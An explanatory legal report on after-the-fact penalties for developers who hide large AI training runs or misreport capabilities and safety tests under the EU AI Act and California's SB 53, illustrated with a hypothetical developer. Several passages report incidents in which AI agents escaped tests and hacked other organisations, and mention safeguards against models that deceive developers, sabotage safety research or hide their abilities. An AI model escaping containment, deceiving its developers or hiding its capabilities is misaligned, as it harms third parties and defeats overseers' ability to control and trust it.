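# Penalties after the fact for undisclosed AI training runs and misreported capabilities

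## What developers must disclose and how concealment comes to be punished

Companies that train the largest AI models must tell governments and the public when a very large model is on its way, what it can do, and how they tested it for danger. If an authority learns that a company withheld such a disclosure or made a false one, the company can face penalties after the fact, including fines and court orders. Most of these duties come from two recent laws, the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53. The power to punish violations is newer. The European Commission enforces the AI Act against makers of general-purpose models (models that can do many kinds of tasks, like those behind chatbots), but it could not investigate or fine them before 2 August 2026, as Soares reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026).

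### Training runs, tests and the documents that report them

A training run is one continuous computation that produces or substantially improves an AI model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) single out the "large pre-training run", the foundational run on a large amount of data that builds a model's general abilities. Small experimental runs may come before it, and fine-tuning (further training for particular purposes) may come after. The Commission treats everything the developer does to the model from the start of the large run onwards as work on the same model, so a developer cannot make a large model look smaller by calling each stage a new one.

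Lawmakers measure the size of a run in FLOP, short for floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as one multiplication. Nobody counts them individually, and the Commission describes two ways of estimating the total. The first starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the time they ran in seconds, H the number of operations a chip can perform per second at its peak, and U the share of that peak the chips reached on average. The other method starts from the model:

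C ≈ 6 × P × D

In the formula 6PD, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token: two in the forward pass through the model and four in the backward pass, when the training software works out how to adjust the parameters. Training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens therefore takes about 7.5×10^22 FLOP. Developers may use either method as long as the estimate is, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30 per cent.

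Some of what counts toward the total is open to argument. If a developer has a model write 100 practice texts and trains on the best 10, the computation behind all 100 counts. Safety tests do not count, and neither do failed experiments from which only the staff learned something. When a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, which is called distillation, the Commission also leaves out the computation used to train the parent model. A developer that distils a small model from a huge unreleased one may therefore legally report a modest figure. Two thresholds matter most in what follows. The AI Act presumes that a model above 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk" and attaches extra duties to it. SB 53 applies above 10^26 FLOP and adds later fine-tuning to the original run.

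A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. Many evaluations cover harmless skills such as mathematics or programming. Others test for dangerous abilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or helping someone build a biological weapon. A model passes one of these if its skill stays below the level that the developer has marked as dangerous, and fails if it reaches that level.

Developers publish these results with the model in a system card, which also describes the model's safeguards. SB 53 requires a "transparency report" with each new model and accepts a system card in its place. Under the statute, archived by AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the largest developers must summarise in that document how they assessed catastrophic risks, what they found and how far outside evaluators took part. They may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but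 must explain the redactions and keep the full version for five years.

The safety framework, which underlies the system card, is the developer's written policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. Frameworks began as voluntary promises, but SB 53 requires large developers to publish one and comply with it, so an enforcer can judge a company's conduct against its own written policy.

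### Three wrongs that call for different proof

A developer that hides a training run can be punished for failing to report it, even if it never made a false statement. Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the 10^25 threshold or of learning that it will cross it. Because developers plan large runs and set chips aside months ahead, the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before they start, so the notice will often fall due during training. To punish a failure to notify, an authority has to prove that the run took place, that it was large enough and that no notice arrived. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers, explains that the Act generally does not apply to research and development until a model goes on the market. Notification is one of the exceptions, but it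 concerns models that the developer intends to release, so failure to report a run is much harder to punish when the model never leaves the company.

A developer misreports capabilities when it makes a false statement about what its model can do, for example by publishing a low score on a hacking test when its own records show a high one. Honest scores also vary, however. A model does better when testers give it more attempts, better tools or more carefully written instructions, so a low score may reflect careless testing rather than a lie. SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements allows for this by exempting statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances.

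A developer that misdescribes its safety testing makes a false statement about its own conduct. It may claim that it ran a test its staff skipped, that a model passed an internal procedure it had failed, or that it brought in outside evaluators, without disclosing that they saw very little. The science of evaluation matters less here, because the question is what people at the company did, and investigators can establish that from calendars, logs and messages.

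A single statement can misreport both a model's ability and how it was tested. "The model passed our hacking test" misstates the model's ability if the score was actually too high to pass, and misstates the testing if the framework required a halt that never happened. SB 53 still treats the two separately, with one prohibition on false statements about catastrophic risk and its management and another on false statements about following the framework. An enforcer also has reason to separate them, since a good-faith defence that works for a disputed score may have no chance for a test that nobody ran.

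### Why the sanction comes afterwards

Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 requires a developer to get general permission before training a model, whereas a company must persuade a regulator with trial data before selling a new medicine. The AI Act requires the developer to give notice of a large model, and SB 53 requires it to publish disclosures when it releases one. A developer that keeps quiet therefore faces no official who could stop it by refusing approval.

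The other reason is that the developer holds nearly all the evidence. The allocation plans, chip logs, raw test results and staff messages about them are on its own systems, while outsiders see only the finished model and whatever the company publishes. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers point out that the most demanding European duties depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computation and test results itself. California's legislature responded to a similar problem in SB 53, which directs a state agency reviewing the law's definitions to prefer ones that parties other than the developer can verify. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over a hacking incident, the state's attorney general alleged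 that the company's lack of transparency left the true extent of its violations unknown (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

Concealment tends to come to light late, often because a regulator asks for information or an insider reports it. Regulators usually ask through an information request, which is a demand for documents or answers. The AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models, sent its first requests in late August 2026, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Each request must set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. If the answers are insufficient,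 the Commission can evaluate the model itself. The AI Office also runs a reporting tool for insiders. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) says the tool lets an engineer or contractor submit a report and answer follow-up questions anonymously. SB 53 forbids retaliation against employees who report safety risks or breaches of the law, and the National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026) notes that it also requires large developers to keep an anonymous internal reporting channel.

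People disagree about how much of this needs to end in a fine. Edwin Weijdema, a technology executive at the software company Veeam quoted by Help Net Security, expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year, and thinks an order to stop using a system could hurt more than a one-time payment. The researchers and campaigners in the appeal Soares reports say the credibility of the whole regime depends on using penalties where appropriate. Weijdema may well be right about ordinary lapses. Concealment is different, because a developer that is only ordered to file the missing notice ends up no worse off than a rival who filed on time, and it has benefited from the secrecy in the meantime.

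### Retrospective penalties and retroactive laws

Any penalty for a hidden act comes after the fact. Developers who object that this is unfair are confusing retrospective penalties with retroactive laws. A retrospective penalty is a sanction that an authority imposes now for conduct that was already unlawful when it happened. Courts do this routinely, for example when they convict a burglar a year after the burglary. A retroactive law punishes conduct that was lawful at the time, or punishes it more heavily than the law then provided. If a legislature decided in 2027 that every training run above 10^24 FLOP had needed a notice since 2025, and fined developers for having sent none, that would be retroactive, because nobody could have obeyed the rule at the time of those runs.

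The AI Act has produced a case that falls between the two. Its duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. The Commission says in its guidelines that its lack of enforcement powers never suspended the duties, and that from 2 August 2026 it can fine providers "who are not fully compliant on that date". A developer could reply that it had a duty in 2025 but faced no fine for breaking it, so a fine now would be heavier than the penalty the law then provided. The guidelines cannot settle the point because they do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

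### The case of Company A

Company A is a hypothetical developer used to illustrate these problems. Its yearly turnover is 20 billion, and for simplicity one euro equals one dollar throughout.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 September to 26 December 2025 | Company A trains a model with 2×10^26 FLOP and notifies nobody. |
| 1 February 2026 | It releases the model in the EU and California, with a report claiming that the model passed a dangerous-capability test. Its internal results showed a failure. |
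| April 2026 | It repeats the claim in a public compliance statement. |
| 10 September 2026 | It repeats the claim to the EU in its answer to an information request. |
| November 2026 | An employee reports the matter. |

The run lasted 116 days, or about ten million seconds. A company could reach 2×10^26 FLOP in that time with about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each running at 40 per cent of its peak of just under 10^15 operations per second. The total is twenty times the European threshold and twice the Californian one, so an estimating error within the Commission's 30 per cent margin would not bring it below either. Company A must have known its plans by the first day of training, so its notice was due by 15 September 2025 at the latest. If it claims that it planned a much smaller run and let it grow, the notice was still due two weeks after 6 September, when the model would have passed 10^25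 FLOP at a steady pace.

All three wrongs occur in the table. In September 2025 Company A hides a training run by saying nothing about it. The February report gives a false capability result and also misdescribes the testing, because it presents a failed safety test as a passed one. The April statement adds little new content, but it presents the false claim as proof that the company keeps its rules. In September 2026 Company A repeats the false claim to the regulator, in reply to a request that warned about misleading answers. By the time the employee comes forward, people have been using the model for nine months.

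An enforcer who opens the file in December 2026 has these questions to answer:

1. On each of those dates, did the duty and the penalty for breaking it already exist, and is there still time to act?
2. Which of the laws written for AI developers covers which act, and who may enforce it?
3. Where those laws leave a gap, can general laws against deception fill it?
4. How does an investigator find a run that nobody declared, and prove that it used 2×10^26 FLOP?
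5. What proves that the February report was false, and that Company A knew it?
6. How large a fine suits a company with a turnover of 20 billion, and what should the employee receive?
7. What should happen to the model, which customers now rely on?
8. Will the decision survive an appeal, reach a company in another country and withstand political pressure?
9. Would the prospect of all this have changed what Company A did in September 2025?

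## Checking that the duty and the penalty existed at the time

For each of Company A's acts, an enforcer has to check when the duty began and when a penalty for breaking it began. If either began after the act, the case may fail before anyone looks at the evidence. Courts in the United States and Europe refuse to punish people under laws made after the act, but they disagree about whether a regulator's fine counts as punishment.

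### Which fines the ban on retroactive punishment covers

The US Constitution bars Congress and the states from passing "ex post facto" (after-the-fact) laws. In *Calder v. Bull* (1798), the Supreme Court held that this ban covers only penal laws. Connecticut's legislature had ordered a new hearing on a will that a probate court had rejected, and the couple who lost the inheritance as a result argued unsuccessfully that the order was an ex post facto law. Justice Samuel Chase listed four kinds of law that the ban rules out: those that make an innocent past act criminal, make a past crime more serious, increase the punishment for a past crime, or let prosecutors convict on less evidence than the law required at the time of the act.

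The Ex Post Facto Clause normally doesn't bar retroactive civil fines. If the legislature called a sanction civil, a court will treat it as criminal only on "the clearest proof" that it is punitive in purpose or effect. The Supreme Court applied that test in *Smith v. Doe* (2003), when it let Alaska put people convicted years earlier on a new sex-offender register. In *Hudson v. United States* (1997), a double jeopardy case, the Court had treated a banking regulator's fines on bank officers as civil. SB 53's penalties are labeled civil, and the state recovers them through a civil lawsuit, so the clause would probably not help Company A.

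For civil statutes, American courts use a weaker rule from *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994). Barbara Landgraf left her job after a co-worker sexually harassed her. While her appeal was pending, Congress gave victims of such harassment a right to damages that the old law had not provided, but the Supreme Court held that she could not claim them. A court must first ask whether Congress clearly said that the statute covers earlier conduct. If not, the court asks whether applying it to that conduct would take away rights that people had when they acted, increase their liability for what they had done, or attach new duties to completed transactions. If it would do any of these, the statute governs only later conduct. Congress can override this presumption with clear words, although the Court warned that retroactive punitive damages would raise a serious constitutional question.

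State courts apply similar presumptions, as California's Supreme Court did in *Evangelatos v. Superior Court* (1988). In 2020, New York's highest court used *Landgraf* to stop a new rent law from increasing landlords' liability for past overcharges. Finishing training six days before SB 53 took effect does not by itself protect Company A. SB 53 punishes the false statement, which Company A made in February 2026, and under *Landgraf* a statute is not retroactive merely because some of the background facts predate it.

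The European rule is broader. Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights and Article 49 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights both forbid convicting anyone of something that was not an offence when they did it, or imposing a heavier penalty than the one that applied at the time. Both articles mention only criminal offences, but since *Engel v. Netherlands* (1976) the European Court of Human Rights has considered the nature of the offence and the severity of the possible penalty, as well as the offence's label in national law, when deciding what counts as criminal. In *Menarini Diagnostics v. Italy* (2011), a fair-trial case, it classed a €6 million fine from Italy's competition authority as criminal.

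The EU's Court of Justice applied the ban on retroactive penalties to cartel fines in *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005). Several makers of heating pipes complained that the Commission had calculated their fines under guidelines harsher than its practice at the time of the cartel. They lost because the statutory maximum had not changed and a careful company could have foreseen that the Commission might raise fines within that limit. AI Act fines closely resemble cartel fines. The maximum is a percentage of worldwide turnover, and the European Commission's *Article 101* requires every fine to be "dissuasive". A European court would very likely apply Article 49 to them. It would also have to apply the Charter's rule on lighter penalties, so Company A would benefit if the EU lowered the maximum before the case ended.

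### When each duty and penalty began

| Date | Change in the law |
|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | Executive Order 14110 directs the US government to require reports on very large training runs. |
| 20 January 2025 | President Trump revokes the order. |
| 2 August 2025 | EU duties begin for general-purpose models that reach the market from this date on. |
| 1 January 2026 | SB 53's duties and penalties begin in California. |
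| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models begins. |
| 10 August 2026 | EU time limits for those fines take effect. |
| 1 January 2027 | The RAISE Act, New York's law on the largest AI models, begins. |
| 2 August 2027 | EU deadline for developers of models that were on the market before August 2025. |

The American federal duty to report training runs ended before Company A started training. President Biden's order used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute on supplies for national defence, to require developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations and the results of their safety tests. The Commerce Department proposed a rule for quarterly reports in September 2024 but never completed it. Company A's run was large enough to be covered, but it began more than seven months after the order was revoked, so the company owed no report under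 it.

A developer that ignored a binding federal demand in 2024 would be in a worse position. In *United States v. Hark* (1944), the Supreme Court let prosecutors pursue sellers who had broken a wartime price regulation that the government had since revoked, because the statute behind it was still in force. The same reasoning could apply to a refusal to report in 2024. But prosecutors would need to show that a demand legally bound that particular company, and an administration that abolished the duty has little reason to look for one.

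In the EU, the AI Act's duties on developers of general-purpose models apply a year before the Commission can fine them for a breach, because of a few words in the Act's timetable. As reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the timetable applies the chapters on general-purpose models and on penalties from 2 August 2025, "with the exception of Article 101", which contains the Commission's fining power. EU lawmakers kept those words when they amended the timetable in July 2026. Although the original lawmakers chose to delay the fines, they brought the duties forward because the technology and its adoption were moving so fast, according to the recital (explanatory text in the Act's preamble) in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113*.

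For older models, the date of release matters more than the date of training. The European Commission's *General FAQ* treats a model as released when it first becomes available in the EU by almost any route, including a programming interface, a download or a product that contains the model. A developer under investigation therefore has a reason to claim that some obscure version of its model was available in July 2025, since that could postpone its duties by two years. Company A cannot make this claim because it only started training in September.

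New York's RAISE Act cannot apply to Company A's February 2026 report. The statute took effect eleven months later, so a penalty under it would create new liability for a completed act. If Company A publishes the same false result again in 2027, the Act can apply to that new statement.

### Whether the Commission can fine conduct from the gap year

Developers' duties already applied in the year before August 2026, but the European Commission promised some leniency during that year. The AI Office would treat a developer that had signed the EU's voluntary code of practice as acting in good faith, even if it had not yet carried out every commitment. A company that hid a whole training run would be unlikely to benefit from this leniency.

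One argument for allowing fines is that nobody was taken by surprise. The EU published the AI Act in July 2024, and the text gave both the date the duties would begin and the date the fines would begin. Lawyers explained these dates to clients at the time, for example in DLA Piper's *Latest wave of obligations under the EU AI Act take effect* (2025). A developer that broke the rules in September 2025 knew that it was breaking them and that the Commission would soon be able to fine companies for it.

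The Commission could also draw on *ThyssenKrupp Nirosta* (2011), which concerned a steel cartel from the 1990s. The treaty that banned the cartel had expired by the time the Commission fined the company, so the Commission used a power from a newer regulation. The Court of Justice accepted this. It held that the power to fine must exist on the day of the decision, while companies' conduct is judged by the rules that applied when they acted. On that reasoning, Article 101 of the AI Act would only need to be in force when the Commission signs the decision against Company A. The comparison is flawed because the old steel treaty already provided for fines while the cartel was running, whereas the AI Act provided for none against Company A in 2025.

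*Welch v. United Kingdom* (1995) is the most serious obstacle for the Commission. Police arrested Peter Welch in November 1986 for drug offences he had committed that year. Parliament had passed an act in July 1986 that let courts confiscate the proceeds of drug trafficking, but the confiscation powers came into force only in January 1987. A court later used them against Welch. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation of Article 7, even though drug dealing was already illegal and Parliament had passed the act before his offending ended. Company A's position in the gap year is very similar. No fine was available at the time for an act that was over before 2 August 2026, and it is hard to see how the Commission could lawfully impose one now.

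The Commission has a stronger case when the breach was still going on. EU courts generally apply a new rule at once to the future effects of a situation that began under the old one. A developer still in breach on 2 August 2026 was breaking its duty while the fining power was in force, and it could have avoided the fine by correcting the breach beforehand. In its guidelines, the Commission warns developers who are not fully compliant "on that date", which fits this reading and does not clearly claim a wider power.

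Even then, the Commission should be careful about counting the earlier months when it sets the fine, since Article 101 makes the duration of an infringement a factor. In *Veeber v. Estonia (No. 2)* (2003), the European Court of Human Rights found a violation because Estonian courts had convicted a businessman under a 1995 tax provision for conduct that partly predated it. The Court found no violation in *Rohlena v. Czech Republic* (2015), where a man had abused his wife from 2000 to 2006 and the specific offence of domestic abuse dated from 2004, because his earlier assaults had already been crimes and treating all the abuse as one offence did not make his sentence heavier. A breach in the gap year was unlawful but carried no fine, so it looks more like *Veeber*. It is safer to count the duration from 2 August 2026 and use the earlier months only as evidence of what the company knew and intended.

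Much therefore depends on which of Company A's duties continue. Developers must assess and reduce the risks from a very large model while people are using it, and must keep its technical documentation up to date for as long as it exists. If the false test result is still in that documentation, Company A is in breach every day it stays there. By contrast, publishing the report in February and the compliance statement in April were single acts that ended well before August.

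The missing notice is the hardest case. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that runs a guide to the AI Act, argues that the fining power probably covers the duty to notify, since Article 101 refers broadly to "the relevant provisions" of the Act. But the duty has a two-week deadline, which suggests that a developer breaks it once, on the day the deadline passes. EU merger law supports this reading. The Commission fined the salmon farmer Marine Harvest for buying a competitor without prior approval, and in 2020 the Court of Justice treated the failure to notify as instantaneous and only the separate breach of going ahead with the purchase as continuing.

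The US Supreme Court took a similar approach in *Toussie v. United States* (1970). Robert Toussie had to register for military service within days of turning 18 in 1959, and prosecutors charged him in 1967. A government regulation described registration as a continuing duty, but the Court held that the offence was complete when the registration window closed, because Congress had not said otherwise in the statute. Company A could make the same objection to the Commission's guidelines. The Commission could reply that the notice serves a continuing purpose, since the Act requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of the riskiest models, and the list stays wrong until Company A gives notice. This argument is reasonable, but a cautious Commission would base its case on the safety and documentation duties and add the missing notice as a further charge.

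The Commission can also create a more straightforward case by asking questions now. Article 101 separately allows fines for misleading answers and for refusing a measure the Commission has requested. If the Commission asks Company A about the 2025 run and the company lies, the lie is new conduct that Article 101 already makes punishable by a fine. Company A has already exposed itself to such a fine with its answer of 10 September 2026.

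Some of these questions may soon reach a court. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, people familiar with the matter expect the Commission to open proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI in December 2026 or January 2027 over incidents in which their AI agents broke out of tests and hacked other organisations. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. OpenAI disclosed its incident in July, before the fining power began in August. It could argue that any failure of risk assessment had ended by then, and the Commission would have to show that the failure continued.

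### How long the authority has to act

The EU had no specific time limit for these fines until the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). Article 10 gives the Commission five years from the day of the conduct, or from the day it stops if the developer continues or repeats it. The five years restart each time the Commission takes a step to investigate the conduct, such as requesting information, requesting access to a model, issuing an invitation to a structured dialogue or opening proceedings. The outer limit is ten years.

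If the Commission takes no further step, it can fine Company A for its false answer until 10 September 2031. Article 12 starts the count on the next working day, which might add a day, but it would be unwise for an authority to rely on that. If the Commission sends a follow-up request on 1 March 2027, it has until 1 March 2032. If it then opens proceedings on 1 June 2031, the new period runs to 1 June 2036. Another request in 2035 would extend the period to 2040, but the outer limit ends the Commission's power to fine on 10 September 2036.

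Time spent in court does not count. Suppose Company A challenges a fine and the Court of Justice annuls it after three years because of a procedural mistake. The outer limit moves to 10 September 2039, and the Commission can correct the mistake and fine the company again. Once a fine is final, the Commission has five years under Article 11 to collect it. Each attempt to enforce payment restarts that period, with no outer limit. The period also pauses while the company has permission to pay later or a court has suspended payment.

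The form and subject of an investigative step can affect whether it restarts the limitation period. The AI Office prefers to begin with an informal "technical compliance dialogue", according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication. Article 10 covers "any action" taken for an investigation but does not list these dialogues among its examples, so an authority that talks to a developer for years without a formal request risks letting the limitation period run. Some of the first requests in August 2026 dealt with safety and outside evaluations, as Mondaq reports, while others asked more than 30 companies about copyright and summaries of their training data. A request about evaluations could plausibly restart the period for a false test result, but a request about copyright would be a poor basis for restarting it for a hidden run. In *CMA CGM* (2003), EU judges annulled fines on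 a group of shipping lines because the Commission's later requests had not validly interrupted the five-year period.

These rules took effect after most of Company A's conduct and make no exception for older acts. That is unlikely to make them unlawful. In *Coëme v. Belgium* (2000), the European Court of Human Rights allowed Belgium to extend a limitation period that had not yet run out, and no shorter period ever applied to Company A. By contrast, in *Stogner v. California* (2003) the US Supreme Court struck down a law that let prosecutors bring charges after the old deadline had passed. The EU seems settled on its approach, since the Commission's draft of March 2026 already contained the same periods (PPC Land, 2026). *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes a further draft, affecting Google and Meta among others, under which six kinds of investigative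 step would each restart a five-year period, again with a ten-year cap.

US federal agencies also usually have five years, but they cannot restart the period by investigating. Under 28 U.S.C. § 2462, the general rule for civil fines, the government must sue within five years of when its claim arose. In *Gabelli v. SEC* (2013), the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, had sued two fund managers in 2008 over a trading arrangement that ended in 2002. It argued that the five years should start only when it could have discovered the fraud. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It reasoned that courts give fraud victims extra time because ordinary people are not constantly looking for fraud, whereas the SEC exists to look for it and can demand documents and pay informants. The Court also thought that companies should not face the threat of punishment indefinitely.

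*Gabelli* did not decide whether the five-year period pauses when the offender takes further steps to hide what it did, because the SEC had dropped that argument. The question matters for AI developers because outsiders cannot see their records. The EU regulation does not pause the period for concealment. A developer escapes the fine if it conceals for five years that a single statement was false and no one takes an investigative step in that time. The Commission can restart the period, but this helps only if it has begun asking about the right conduct.

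California's attorney general may have far less time. SB 53 sets no limitation period, so the state's general rules apply. Section 340 of the Code of Civil Procedure allows one year to sue for a statutory penalty owed to the people of the state. On that reading, the deadline for Company A's report of 1 February 2026 is 1 February 2027, less than three months after the employee came forward. The attorney general could argue for three years, because California courts have sometimes refused to apply the one-year rule to penalties that a judge may choose not to award. The state's general law against unfair business practices allows four years.

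Concealment could also give the attorney general more time. California courts pause the limitation period when a defendant has fraudulently hidden the wrong, until the other side discovers it or should have discovered it. The attorney general could argue that Company A kept the real test results secret and that nobody outside knew until November 2026, which would move a one-year deadline to November 2027. Company A would answer that the state is relying on the original lie and has shown no separate effort to hide it. The repeated claims in April and September weaken that answer, but an attorney general who can file by 1 February 2027 has no good reason to risk a later filing.

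## Choosing among the laws written for AI developers

The European Commission and California's attorney general both still have time to act against Company A, but they would have to bring different cases. The AI Act requires developers to report very large training runs to the regulator, but it has no general ban on misleading the public about a model. SB 53 has such a ban but does not require developers to report runs, so holding Company A accountable for everything it did would take both laws.

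### What the AI Act requires

The Act's strictest duties apply to models with systemic risk. Article 52 sets out the first, a two-week notice for models above 10^25 FLOP. PPC Land reports that the notice must include an estimate of the computation and the method used to make it. The deadline is early so that the AI Office can prepare before the model reaches the market, according to the Act's preamble, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52 Procedure* prints beside the article. This matters most for models that anyone will be able to download, because the rules are harder to enforce after such a release.

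A developer may argue that its model is harmless despite its size, but it has to send that argument with the notice. Company A sent no notice, so it cannot excuse its silence now by claiming that the model turned out to be safe. The Commission can classify an unreported model as a systemic risk on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. It can rely on criteria other than computation, such as the model's abilities and the number of its users. If the size of a run is in dispute, the Commission can therefore bring the model under the safety duties first and settle the FLOP count later, although it needs the count to punish the missing notice.

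Two further articles cover testing and records. Article 53 applies to all general-purpose models, with some exemptions for open-source ones. The developer must keep technical documentation of how it trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found, and must give this to the AI Office on request. It must also tell companies that build the model into their own products what the model's capabilities and limits are. Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk. The developer must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (organised attempts to find its weaknesses and ways to misuse it), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

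None of this obliges a developer to publish its test results. A company could say nothing in public about a hacking test and still comply, as long as its documentation was complete and it dealt with the risk. If a company publishes a false score but keeps its internal documentation accurate, the publication itself does not appear to breach any article of the AI Act.

Article 101 sets out when the Commission can impose a fine. In the text that the European Commission publishes, a developer of a general-purpose model is liable if it intentionally or negligently does one of the following:

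- (a) infringes the relevant provisions of the Act;
- (b) fails to comply with a request for documents or information, or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information;
- (c) fails to comply with a measure that the Commission has requested, such as a step to reduce a risk;
- (d) fails to give the Commission access to the model for an evaluation.

Ground (a) covers the hidden run and the bad documentation. The other three protect the investigation, and the Commission can use them without first proving that the developer broke a safety rule. The Commission can therefore fine a company for giving a misleading answer about a safe model. Because the law also covers companies that act "negligently", the Commission would not need to show that anyone at Company A meant to deceive if the company's lawyers copied the false test result into their reply without checking it.

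Only the Commission can impose these fines, and it must first send the developer its preliminary findings and hear the reply. According to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, the AI Office, which investigates, has around 125 staff. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, considers that far too few.

### The first information requests

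The Commission confirmed on 1 September 2026 that it had sent its first information requests but did not name the recipients, Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reported. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55, according to Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers in the EU.

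OpenAI and Anthropic became known as recipients of requests in October. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described an inquiry into the two companies over their agents' break-ins. Both had already disclosed documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient, according to a summary of the story in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that the Commission was still reviewing companies' replies on 11 October and that Chinese developers were among those it had asked. A request is not a finding of wrongdoing, and the next step would be the formal proceedings that Bloomberg's sources expect.

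The AI Office titled its requests "Simple request for information", and Company A might cite the word "simple" in its defence. Under the Act's separate rules for AI systems (products built on models), a company may ignore a simple request, although Mondaq notes that it risks a fine if it gives a misleading answer. Article 101, which covers developers of general-purpose models, penalises both a failure to comply and a misleading answer, so the title would not help Company A.

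The Act's duty to report serious incidents has already caused difficulty. In May 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had sent no formal incident report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The article adds that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before the duty applies. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the later attack on Hugging Face reportable but warns that future incidents may not be. Until the Commission or a court settles the question, an enforcer should be wary of building a concealment case on an unreported incident. The notification duty is easier to apply because it depends on a numerical threshold.

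### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies to a "frontier developer", meaning a company that has trained, or has begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Stricter duties apply to large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Company A finished its run before SB 53 took effect, but the law still covers it because it "has trained" such a model. Its revenue of 20 billion makes it a large frontier developer.

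Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) summarises a large developer's deadlines and reporting duties:

- The developer must review its safety framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and the reason for the change.
- It must publish its transparency report before or at the moment it makes a new model available to others.
- It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models inside the company. These summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule.
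- It must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

SB 53 has two bans on false statements. The one about risk covers only "catastrophic" risk, which means the model could contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack by the model with no meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from control. SB 53 offers no remedy if a developer exaggerates its model's skill at mathematics. Company A's claim falls within the ban only if the test it failed measured a danger of this kind. A test of whether a model can help build biological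 weapons would clearly count, but a hacking test would count only with evidence that the model could do damage on that scale without human direction.

The penalty clause is narrower than the list of duties. Public.Law's copy of *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for a large frontier developer that fails to publish or transmit a compliant document, makes a banned statement, fails to report an incident or fails to follow its framework. Only the attorney general can sue. The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk also binds smaller frontier developers, but the clause does not penalize them for breaking it. A new company with billions from investors and almost no revenue could train a model as large as Company A's, lie about its dangers and owe nothing under this clause.

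### The Midas Project's allegations against OpenAI

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, has twice accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by breaking its own safety commitments. OpenAI denies both accusations.

The first allegation came in February 2026, a few days after OpenAI released the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first that OpenAI rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that the framework requires special safeguards at that level against a model that deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

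OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked it. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the system card. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, answered that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project also pointed out that OpenAI had no definitive test for long-range autonomy. OpenAI had relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its staff, even though its previous model already led public benchmarks for autonomous work.

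Calvin's objection is the more useful one to an enforcer. The attorney general would have to prove that OpenAI broke its framework, and OpenAI's inability to prove that its model lacked autonomy does not establish that. A judge can settle the question of wording by reading the document. The timing also counts against OpenAI. A developer that wants to relax a commitment can revise its framework and publish its reasons, and the rule on revisions would have little point if a remark in a system card could do the same. OpenAI's best answer is that it explained an existing rule without changing it.

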